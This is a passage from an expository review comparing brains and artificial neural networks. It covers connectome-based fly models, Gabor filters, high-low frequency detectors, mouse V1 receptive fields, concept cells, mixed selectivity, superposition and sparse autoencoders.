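Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested all 50 models on an illusion. When flies see a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually and then drops sharply, over and over, they turn as if it were moving, and they largely stop doing so if experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted beforehand that at least 35 models would report motion in the direction the fly turns. Only three models did so for each of the pattern's two versions, and no model did so for both. Silencing T4 and T5 almost abolished motion detection in 40 models but left more of it intact in the other ten. Dhawan cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) which suggests that recording from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can be enough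 to resolve such disagreements between models.

Modellers often try to show that wiring matters by comparing a model that has the real connectome with one whose connections have been shuffled. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that they often adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the shuffled wiring, which might have done better with other values. Liu built a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, and trained it to associate 60 odours with reward or punishment. With values chosen to suit the real wiring, the model's accuracy was 0.09 higher with that wiring than with one kind of shuffled wiring. The difference remained when each wiring got its own best values. But when Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring.

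The model with the real wiring failed to learn at all when it had the mix of active cells that imaging suggests. Since flies do learn, the model must be missing something, so these results do not mean that flies have bad wiring. Other claims held in every version of the test, including that it helps to keep the dopamine neurons for reward separate from those for punishment, and that the fly's heading circuit needs its real layout.

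Other researchers have found clearer advantages for real wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learned to control a simulated body faster and more accurately than randomly wired networks, including one in which every neuron kept its original number of connections. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports a similar advantage in recognising colours, shapes and numbers of objects. But *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an apparent advantage in Lappalainen and colleagues' model changed substantially once the comparison used a fairer starting point and a stricter shuffle. The benefit of real wiring probably depends on the task, and a network can learn well even if its units don't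 behave like the fly's neurons.

A simulation can also avoid tuning altogether. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of the fly's brain that used weights from the connectome and values fixed in advance for everything else. The simulation predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. This is good evidence that wiring can reveal neurons' causal roles, at least in fairly direct pathways from a sense to a movement.

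### The code and the weights

Researchers have all the values for an artificial network that they lack for the fly, but these are not enough to explain how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can read and understand the code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can look at them and explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

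Their explanation is that some skills can't be compressed into a short description. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Engineers have trouble shrinking image-recognition networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to make sense of. Networks learn from a world full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording think the same applies to brains, and advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn.

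This is good advice for anyone who wants to know why networks work in general, but less useful for finding out what one particular network does. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models had the same code, wiring and task, so the only way to find out whether T4c in a given model preferred upward or downward motion was to look inside that model. A network can also contain too many facts to list and still store and retrieve them by a method that is simple to describe. Lindsay claims only that there should be some description shorter than the full list of weights and activations. Lillicrap and Kording do not rule this out, and they agree that a trained network must be far easier to explain than a human brain.

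### What an experiment on a network can show

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways researchers conclude too much from a result. One is to assume that a network uses any information that can be read from its activity. Researchers often test for information by training a simple program, called a probe, to decode it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but later parts of the network may ignore it. Language models, for example, can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to change or remove it and see whether the output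 changes as expected.

Even then, knowing that a part matters is different from knowing what it does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Each of the 186 transistors was causally relevant to only one game, but its role was something like carrying a digit in a sum.

Lesions can also mislead researchers about whether a part matters. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if experimenters destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream, which makes the region look more important than it is.

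In language models, removing a part can instead make it look less important than it is, as may have happened when experimenters silenced area LIP. When a researcher ablates an attention head, which moves information between tokens, later parts of the model may partly compensate, an effect known as self-repair. This happens immediately, unlike the recovery in the finch's brain, because the later parts respond differently to the altered activity without any change in the model's weights. The amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

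Combining interventions can show what none of them could show alone. When mice prepare a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain become active. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

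In all these experiments, researchers must decide which parts to test. In language models, they often choose features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. Hu and colleagues warn that the activity can also be divided up in other ways.

Suppose, for example, that two units represent shapes, with red things adding (1, 0) to their activations and squares adding (0, 1). A red square then produces (1, 1). One autoencoder might learn the features "red" and "square" and describe the red square as their sum. Another might have room for a third feature, "red square", which points along (1, 1), and use that alone. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the second needs only one active feature, so training that rewards using few features will favour it, even if the network always treats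 colour and shape separately. The learned features therefore depend partly on how many the autoencoder can learn and how strongly training favours using few at once.

Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders trained separately on the same network found different individual features but agreed better on the subspaces those features cover. In the example, too, both sets of features cover the same plane. A researcher could test which description fits the network by removing the "red" part from the activations for a red square and checking whether the network still recognises a square.

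## Edge detectors and high-low frequency detectors in vision

The best-known similarity between artificial networks and brains is how they begin to process an image. Many neurons in V1 respond to edges and bars at a particular angle, and so do many units in the first layer of a network trained to classify photographs.

### Gabor filters

The receptive field of one of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells consists of parallel bands. Light in some bands excites the cell, and light in the bands between them inhibits it. The usual mathematical description is the Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

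g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

The cosine produces alternating positive and negative bands, and λ is the distance from one positive band to the next. The coordinates x′ and y′ are x and y rotated by an angle θ, which sets the tilt of the bands. The phase φ shifts the bands sideways. The exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre, with σ setting the size of the patch and γ its elongation.

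A model simple cell is a rectified linear unit whose inputs are the brightness at each point of the image and whose weights are the values of g. Neuroscientists have fitted models of this form to many kinds of sensory neuron. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* that this type of unit is also the most common in artificial networks.

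A common model of a complex cell's tolerance for small shifts squares the outputs of two Gabor filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees, then adds the squares. If the image is a striped pattern (a grating) shifted by an angle ψ, the two filter outputs are proportional to cos ψ and sin ψ. With no shift they are 1 and 0, and with a shift of 60 degrees they are 0.5 and 0.87. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so the model cell's output stays the same as the grating moves.

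Image classifiers learn Gabor filters during training, without anyone building them in. According to *Curve Detectors*, an article on InceptionV1, researchers widely agree that these filters often form in the first convolutional layer. The newsletter Dynamically Typed lists "Complex Gabor" units among the features that Olah and his colleagues found in InceptionV1's first five layers. Olah's group named them after complex cells because each unit adds up Gabor units with the same tilt but different phases, much as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells in the cortex.

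The receptive fields of real simple cells are less regular than Gabor functions. Neuroscientists often fit a Gabor function to a noisy measurement and then use the fit in place of the data. Pandey and colleagues kept the irregularities and modelled each receptive field as a random draw from a distribution of wavy, localised patterns. The draws looked much like receptive fields measured in V1 of mice and monkeys, so the textbook comparison looks neat partly because the data have been cleaned up.

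### What the images contribute

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that similar filters appear when the only goal is to describe photographs economically. They cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes and looked for a set of patterns b₁, b₂ and so on, such that adding up just a few of them would reproduce any patch. For a patch I, they minimised

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢbᵢ)² + β Σ S(aᵢ)

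where aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the patch. The first term is the error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty that grows as more of the amounts differ from zero, and β sets how much it counts. The procedure finds the best amounts for a batch of patches, shifts the patterns slightly to lower E, and repeats. This is called sparse coding, and the sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on language models apply the same idea to a network's activations.

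The patterns started out random and became small striped patches at various tilts, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Edges in photographs tend to continue in a line, so one striped patch can represent what would otherwise take many separate dots. If the procedure were run on patches of pure random noise, which contain no edges, it would not favor stripes.

Olshausen and Field's procedure produced Gabor-like filters without using labels or any information about neurons. Finding such filters in both a cat and a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the two have anything else in common. They may just have adapted to the same kind of images. Pandey and colleagues' results fit this view. When they gave a network fixed random weights that resembled V1 receptive fields and trained only its output layer, it learned some artificial tasks from fewer examples than a network with unstructured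 random weights. Such filters seem useful to almost any system that processes images.

First-layer filters and V1 simple cells respond similarly, but their wiring is different. A first-layer filter reads the pixels directly, while V1 receives signals that the retina and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, have already processed. The filter therefore has no counterpart to the row of round receptive fields that a simple cell adds up in Hubel and Wiesel's account.

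### Curves and the universality hypothesis

Deeper in InceptionV1, some units respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to arcs in one orientation, and its weights show how it combines the outputs of earlier units that detect lines and slighter curves. A unit that detects an arch, for example, has positive weights from detectors of upward-sloping lines on its left, horizontal lines at the top, and downward-sloping lines on its right. It has negative weights from detectors of lines with the wrong slope for their position, so a bundle of lines at random angles does not activate it much. Units that detect arcs in other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

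Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt this circuit from scratch, setting the weights with a small program instead of copying them from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-made units responded much like the originals to artificial curves of various radii and orientations. The rebuilt circuit handled colours and textures less well, so the researchers had understood the main mechanism but missed some of what the trained weights add.

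*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used examples like this to argue for three claims. The first two are that networks contain features people can understand, and that the weights between features form circuits people can also understand. The third, known as the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This hypothesis is about artificial networks, but if it also held for brains, neuroscientists could use the features found in a network to decide what to look for in an animal.

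Edge and curve detectors are a poor test of this extended version. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so network researchers knew what to look for. It would be more impressive if researchers described an unfamiliar feature in a network before others found it in a brain.

### High-low frequency detectors

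Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance, and it is high in fine grain and low in blur or smooth shading. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 units that respond when one side of their receptive field contains high frequencies and the other side contains low ones. The units are in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1, and the researchers had not expected to find them.

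Feature visualisation produced images with fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. This contrast remained even when the researchers optimised a set of images to differ from one another. The photographs that most activated one unit included a microphone's metal lattice and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in sharp focus against a blurred background. The unit also responded to the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, so it can detect a boundary within a single object. The researchers then made artificial images with a chosen frequency on each side and rotated them. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units covered the full 360 degrees.

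The units that feed into these detectors fall into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns in general and one that responds to coarse patterns. The researchers confirmed the grouping with matrix factorisation, a way of approximating a large table of weights by a few underlying patterns. In simplified form, a detector for fine texture on the left computes

(fine on left − fine on right) + (coarse on right − coarse on left)

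If the left side is purely fine and the right side purely coarse, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If the whole picture is fine, the first bracket is 1 − 1 and the total is 0. Swapping the two sides gives −2, which the rectifier turns into 0. All 15 detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements.

The next layer uses the output of the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest weights from these detectors, eight detect some kind of boundary. These eight respond largely regardless of which side has the finer detail, and they combine the detectors' output with edges and differences in colour.

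The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also found likely candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places. This is good evidence for universality among image classifiers. But these networks all learned from photographs, which often show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, and the researchers acknowledge that networks trained on some artificial set of images might not develop the detectors. The training images may explain most of the similarity, as with Gabor filters.

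### Neurons with a two-part receptive field

The counterpart in a brain comes from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They wanted to know how much an image can change before a neuron in V1 stops responding to it. Experimenters usually study this with gratings or pictures of familiar objects, and so can only discover the kinds of tolerance they thought of beforehand. Ding and colleagues let an optimiser look for them, using a method called an inception loop, which goes from the brain to a model and back. (Despite the name, it does not involve InceptionV1.)

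On the first day, awake mice looked at 5,100 different photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded thousands of V1 neurons by calcium imaging. The experimenters showed 100 of the photographs ten times to measure how much each neuron's response to the same photograph varied. They also tracked each mouse's pupil and running, both of which affect activity in V1.

The researchers trained a convolutional network overnight as a digital twin of the recorded neurons. The network uses the same three layers of filters for all the neurons, and a separate set of weights for each neuron to predict its response from the filters' output. Other parts of the model correct for the mice's eye movements and running. For photographs not used in training, the median correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, after correction for the noise ceiling.

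The researchers used the twin for feature visualisation. For each neuron, they first computed the single image that excited its model most. They then added different random noise to this image to make 20 starting images, and optimised these to differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while still producing at least 85 per cent of the best image's response. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, an earlier version of the paper by Ding, Tran and colleagues, explains that they chose this threshold because a standard model of a complex cell still gives at least 85 per cent of its maximum response for gratings of every phase. In a check on simulated cells, the method correctly produced nearly identical striped patches for simple cells and striped patches of different phases for complex cells.

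On the second day, the experimenters found the same neurons again and showed the mice the new images. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, compared with the 85 per cent that the twin predicted. When the experimenters instead altered the best image in random directions, the response was only 55 per cent of that to the varied images, even though the alterations were smaller. The optimiser had therefore found particular changes that the neurons tolerate.

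Some neurons behaved like simple cells, and a few like complex cells. Many had a receptive field in two parts. These neurons responded best to a fixed pattern in one part and a certain texture in the other, where it made little difference which piece of the texture appeared. The University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release from some of the researchers, gives the exact arrangement of a mouth and nose as an example of a fixed pattern, and a bird's plumage as an example of a texture.

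Ding and colleagues tested two kinds of constructed image on the real neurons to check that the two-part structure came from the mouse and not from the twin. When they filled the whole receptive field with random pieces of a texture optimised for the neuron, it responded only 31 per cent as strongly as it had to the varied images. When they kept part of the best image fixed and varied the texture only in the rest, it responded 86 per cent as strongly. A twin with a different design produced similar images. These results make it unlikely that the modelling created the two parts.

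The texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part in about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and lower frequencies in about 5 per cent. The researchers also took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with gratings. Of the neurons, 99.1 per cent preferred a picture with a boundary, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating without one. The best boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2 per cent of the neurons, in tilt alone for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. The researchers ran this test only on the twins, so it is weaker evidence than the responses they recorded in mice.

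### Comparing the units with the neurons

The network result appeared first, in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* in January 2021. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) presented an early form of the mouse result in March 2022. But the mouse study was not designed to test a prediction from networks. The idea that visual cortex detects boundaries between textures is also older than both findings, and Ding and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on it.

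The mouse researchers stated the parallel more strongly in some versions of their paper than in others. The abstract of the first preprint, by Ding and colleagues (2023), does not mention artificial units. The revision of April 2025 adds a sentence saying that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, which suggests that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract in *Nature Neuroscience* drops this sentence. The discussion in the published paper still says that the neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, but makes the more cautious and defensible suggestion that the two kinds of system may share this feature.

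Both the units and the neurons prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and both tolerate some variation in the fine detail. A high-low frequency detector gets its input from units that respond to fine or coarse patterns in general, whereas a mouse neuron responds best to a specific pattern in its fixed part. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55 per cent. The texture also matters, since using one from another neuron's images cut the response to 74 per cent. A unit that behaved like this would be partly a texture detector and partly a template for one shape. Ding and colleagues' procedure would work on any network, so researchers could run it on the 15 units to see whether their coarse side is also fixed.

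The proportions also differ. The 15 detectors make up about 6 per cent of the 256 units in mixed3a, whereas about three quarters of the mouse neurons preferred finer detail in their texture part. The two counts use different standards, since people picked out the 15 units as clear cases, while the mouse figure includes any reliable difference. Still, the small specialised family in the network corresponds to a widespread tendency among the mouse neurons.

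Researchers also don't know how far the result extends beyond mice. Digital twins of monkey V1 mostly predict that neurons respond best to images that look like ordinary edges and gratings, and Ding and colleagues call for comparisons with primates. Even the mouse's simple and complex cells may be less typical than textbooks imply. The Allen Institute's *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds* describes a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and contrasts it with early experiments, in which researchers moved a single electrode until they found a neuron that responded reliably to some image.

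The network's detectors and the mouse neurons therefore respond in approximately similar ways. None of these studies compared the population codes of mixed3a and mouse V1. The evidence for a causal role in the network is that the detectors have strong weights to boundary detectors in the next layer. In the mouse, the evidence is that the two parts of the receptive field tend to line up with the outlines of objects in the photographs that excite the neuron most. This suggests that the neurons could help an animal separate objects from their background, but the researchers did not silence them to test whether the mouse got worse at this.

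Ding and colleagues studied the wiring in the MICrONS mouse. This mouse had watched videos instead of the 5,100 photographs, so they used an existing twin of it to predict its responses to photographs, and trained a second twin on the predictions. They gave each neuron a score for how much its 20 varied images differed, from about 0 for a simple cell to about 1 for a complex cell. On average, a neuron scored 0.16 higher than the neuron that sent it input. For pairs of neurons whose fibres ran close together without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14. Neurons with low scores also made more synapses where they had the opportunity.

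These results agree with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that a cell becomes tolerant by combining less tolerant inputs. Ding and colleagues say the earlier evidence for this proposal was mainly correlational. However, the difference between 0.16 and 0.14 is small, and all 706 connected pairs involve the same 19 sending neurons. The scores are also rough. In three other mice, scores from this indirect method had a correlation of only 0.46 with scores from the usual method.

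More importantly for the comparison with InceptionV1, the analysis is about tolerance in general and does not show whether a two-part neuron receives input from neurons tuned to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, as the 15 units do. To find out, researchers would have to trace many of the inputs to a single two-part neuron and work out what each responds to. Ding and colleagues expect that to become possible as people proofread more of the MICrONS map.

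## Concept cells, and units that respond to many things

A neuron in V1 responds to a pattern in one small part of the visual field. At a much later stage of processing, in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, some neurons respond to one particular person in many different pictures. Other neurons respond to mixtures of things, as do many units in language models. The neurons that respond to one person suggest that single neurons are worth interpreting, while the mixed responses suggest that only the activity of a whole population can be interpreted.

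### Neurons that respond to one person

In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin proposed at almost the same time that the brain might have cells for particular familiar things. Lettvin's example was a picture of one's grandmother, which gave the "grandmother cell" its name. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* explains that the idea was hard to test until researchers could record from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains.

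Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues made such recordings for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They showed each patient many pictures of people, places and objects. When a picture made a neuron fire, they showed the patient several different pictures of the same subject. One neuron fired to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to Halle Berry, even when she was masked as Catwoman, and to her written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another neuron the group recorded, in one patient's hippocampus, that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken. A photograph of a person doesn't resemble the sound of their name, so the neuron's response must depend on something the patient had learned. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept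 cells.

A strict grandmother cell would be the only neuron for its subject and would respond to nothing else. The concept cells do not fit this description. The Oprah Winfrey neuron also fired, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston neuron fired to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not to pictures of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. The paper still argues that single neurons with a meaning of their own are common in the brain. This claim is weaker than the strict grandmother cell idea and fits the recordings better.

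Experimenters would also be very unlikely to find concept cells if each person or place had just one neuron. Suppose the region had 100 million neurons and experimenters recorded 100 of them while showing pictures of 100 familiar people and places. The chance of finding any of the matching neurons would be about one in ten thousand. Since experimenters do find concept cells, many neurons must respond to each person or place. A patient also knows far more people and places than experimenters can show in a session, so a neuron that responds to one of the pictures probably responds to other things that they didn't test.

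In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), Mohsen Jamali, Ziv Williams and colleagues recorded from neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while people listened to sentences. Some neurons responded mainly to words in one broad category of meaning, such as food or animals. Their responses depended on the rest of the sentence and could differ between words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son". These neurons are much less selective than the Aniston neuron, and identifying a word requires the responses of a group of them.

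### Units and features that respond to a concept

In *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described similar responses in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. They examined units by collecting the pictures that activated them most and by feature visualisation. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and pictures of the word "spider". Like a concept cell, it responded to the written name as well as the thing. CLIP's ability to read also caused mistakes that a person would not make. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

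Looking only at the examples that activate a unit most strongly can make it seem more selective than it is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the top examples for random directions in activation space formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained units. Convincing evidence that a unit is selective therefore also requires looking at weaker examples and testing what the unit does.

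In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations recorded halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model in public use at the time. One of the resulting features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

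Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare the Golden Gate Bridge feature with concept cells. Their responses are similar, in that both respond to one subject across very different inputs. The causal evidence is better for the feature, because Quian Quiroga's group only recorded from their neurons. However, raising the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum shows what it can do to the model, not what it usually does. A concept cell is also a single neuron, whereas the feature is a direction across many units. For 82 per cent of the features they checked, Templeton and colleagues found no unit in any earlier layer whose activity correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. The 50 random units they inspected typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

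### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to mixtures of variables too. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* distinguishes neurons with pure selectivity, which respond to one variable, from those with mixed selectivity. If the mixture is linear, the effects of the variables add up. If it is nonlinear, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

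Suppose a monkey sees a star or a circle, in red or blue, and must press a lever only for a red star or a blue circle. Let a be 1 for a star and 0 for a circle, and let b be 1 for blue and 0 for red. The monkey should press when exactly one of a and b is 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. Suppose one neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b. A downstream neuron with a linear readout computes w₁a + w₂b and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ.

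No choice of weights will work. The downstream neuron must fire for the red star, where the total is w₁, and for the blue circle, where it is w₂. Both totals must exceed θ, so their sum, w₁ + w₂, must be greater than 2θ. The neuron must stay silent for the red circle, where the total is 0, and for the blue star, where it is w₁ + w₂. Neither total may exceed θ, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂, can be at most 2θ, a contradiction. Adding a neuron with linear mixed selectivity, such as one whose response is a + b, does not help, because any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b.

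A third neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity could fire at rate a × b, so only for a blue star. The readout a + b − 2ab then gives 1 for the red star and the blue circle and 0 for the other two, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Geometrically, the two pure neurons place the four pictures at the corners of a square, and the third neuron lifts one corner off the plane. There are 16 ways to divide four pictures into "press" and "don't press". A linear readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of them, and with the third neuron it can produce all 16.

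Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues applied this reasoning to real neurons in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures, and estimated how many dimensions the population's activity had across the task conditions. Each further dimension lets a linear readout separate the conditions in more ways. Shi and colleagues report that the estimate reached the highest possible value after Rigotti's group enlarged the recorded population by resampling it. A simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise stayed below that value. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests but doesn't prove that the animals relied on the mixed responses.

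Later work has complicated this account. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both of the areas it compares. *INTENSE* (2026) separates a neuron's real selectivity from correlations between the behaviours themselves. For example, if an animal always runs through the middle of a box, a neuron tuned to speed can seem tuned to place as well. With such correlations accounted for, the paper attributes mixed selectivity to small groups of neurons rather than the population at large.

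High-dimensional activity also has a drawback, because a neuron that fires only for a blue star does not help with a green one. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers. At first, their prefrontal activity mixed the numbers with details such as the numbers' order. The activity then represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and this representation carried over to new pairs.

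Artificial networks also show mixed selectivity. In a recurrent network trained to judge either colour or motion, depending on a cue, about 22 per cent of units responded to both the cue and the stimulus, according to *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports mixed selectivity in 99.9 per cent of the units of a reservoir network, whose internal connections are random and never trained. Mixed selectivity alone is therefore weak evidence that a network works like prefrontal cortex, and the pattern of mixing is more informative. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the responses of real prefrontal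 neurons.

### Storing more features than there are units

Units in language models may respond to several things for a different reason. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network cannot give each feature its own unit if it needs to represent more features than it has units. It can still store the features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

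The smallest useful example has three features and two units. Place the directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds its direction to the activations of the two units. Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction and adding up the results gives a reading of that feature. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between directions. A rectifier turns them into 0, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

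If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The rectifier sets the −1 to 0, but the other two readings are half what they should be. Doubling the readings would correct this, but a feature active alone would then read 2 instead of 1. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and both units are at 0, as they are when no feature is active.

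Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1 per cent of the cases where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, this overlap occurs in more than half of those cases. Most features of text are very sparse. For example, few sentences mention any particular bridge.

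This arrangement also makes the units' responses confusing, because each unit responds to more than one feature. The first unit goes up for the first feature and down for the other two, and the second unit responds to the second and third features in opposite directions. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, but there are no more features than units and the readings do not interfere. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

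### How a sparse autoencoder finds the features

In the three-feature example, the directions are known. In a language model, researchers have only the activations and must work out the directions from them. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. For an activation pattern x, the encoder first computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the pattern by adding up the features' directions:

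x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the decoder directions dᵢ, and the biases cᵢ and b to make this loss as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

As in the sparse coding of photographs, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second favours using few features at once. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

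In the two-unit example, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three correct directions and the first feature is active at strength 1. The loss for that input is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is smallest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder's value for the feature is 0.9 instead of the correct 1, because the penalty that makes the features sparse also lowers their values.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a test on ten million tokens. The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on how many it can learn. The larger autoencoders had more specific features, and a single "San Francisco"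 feature in the smallest corresponded to eleven in the largest.

Even the largest autoencoder missed many of the model's features. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, and the trend suggests that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah notes that the model also knows about small coffee shops in San Francisco, and guesses that it has at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found. The autoencoder can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to pick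 out New York City.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition compared

Mixed selectivity and superposition both explain why one neuron or unit responds to several things, but the arithmetic above shows that they use a population differently. The monkey example uses three dimensions to represent two variables so that a simple readout can combine them in any way. The superposition example fits three features into two dimensions, which makes them harder to read. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) calls mixed selectivity the biological counterpart of polysemanticity, which is a reasonable comparison of responses.

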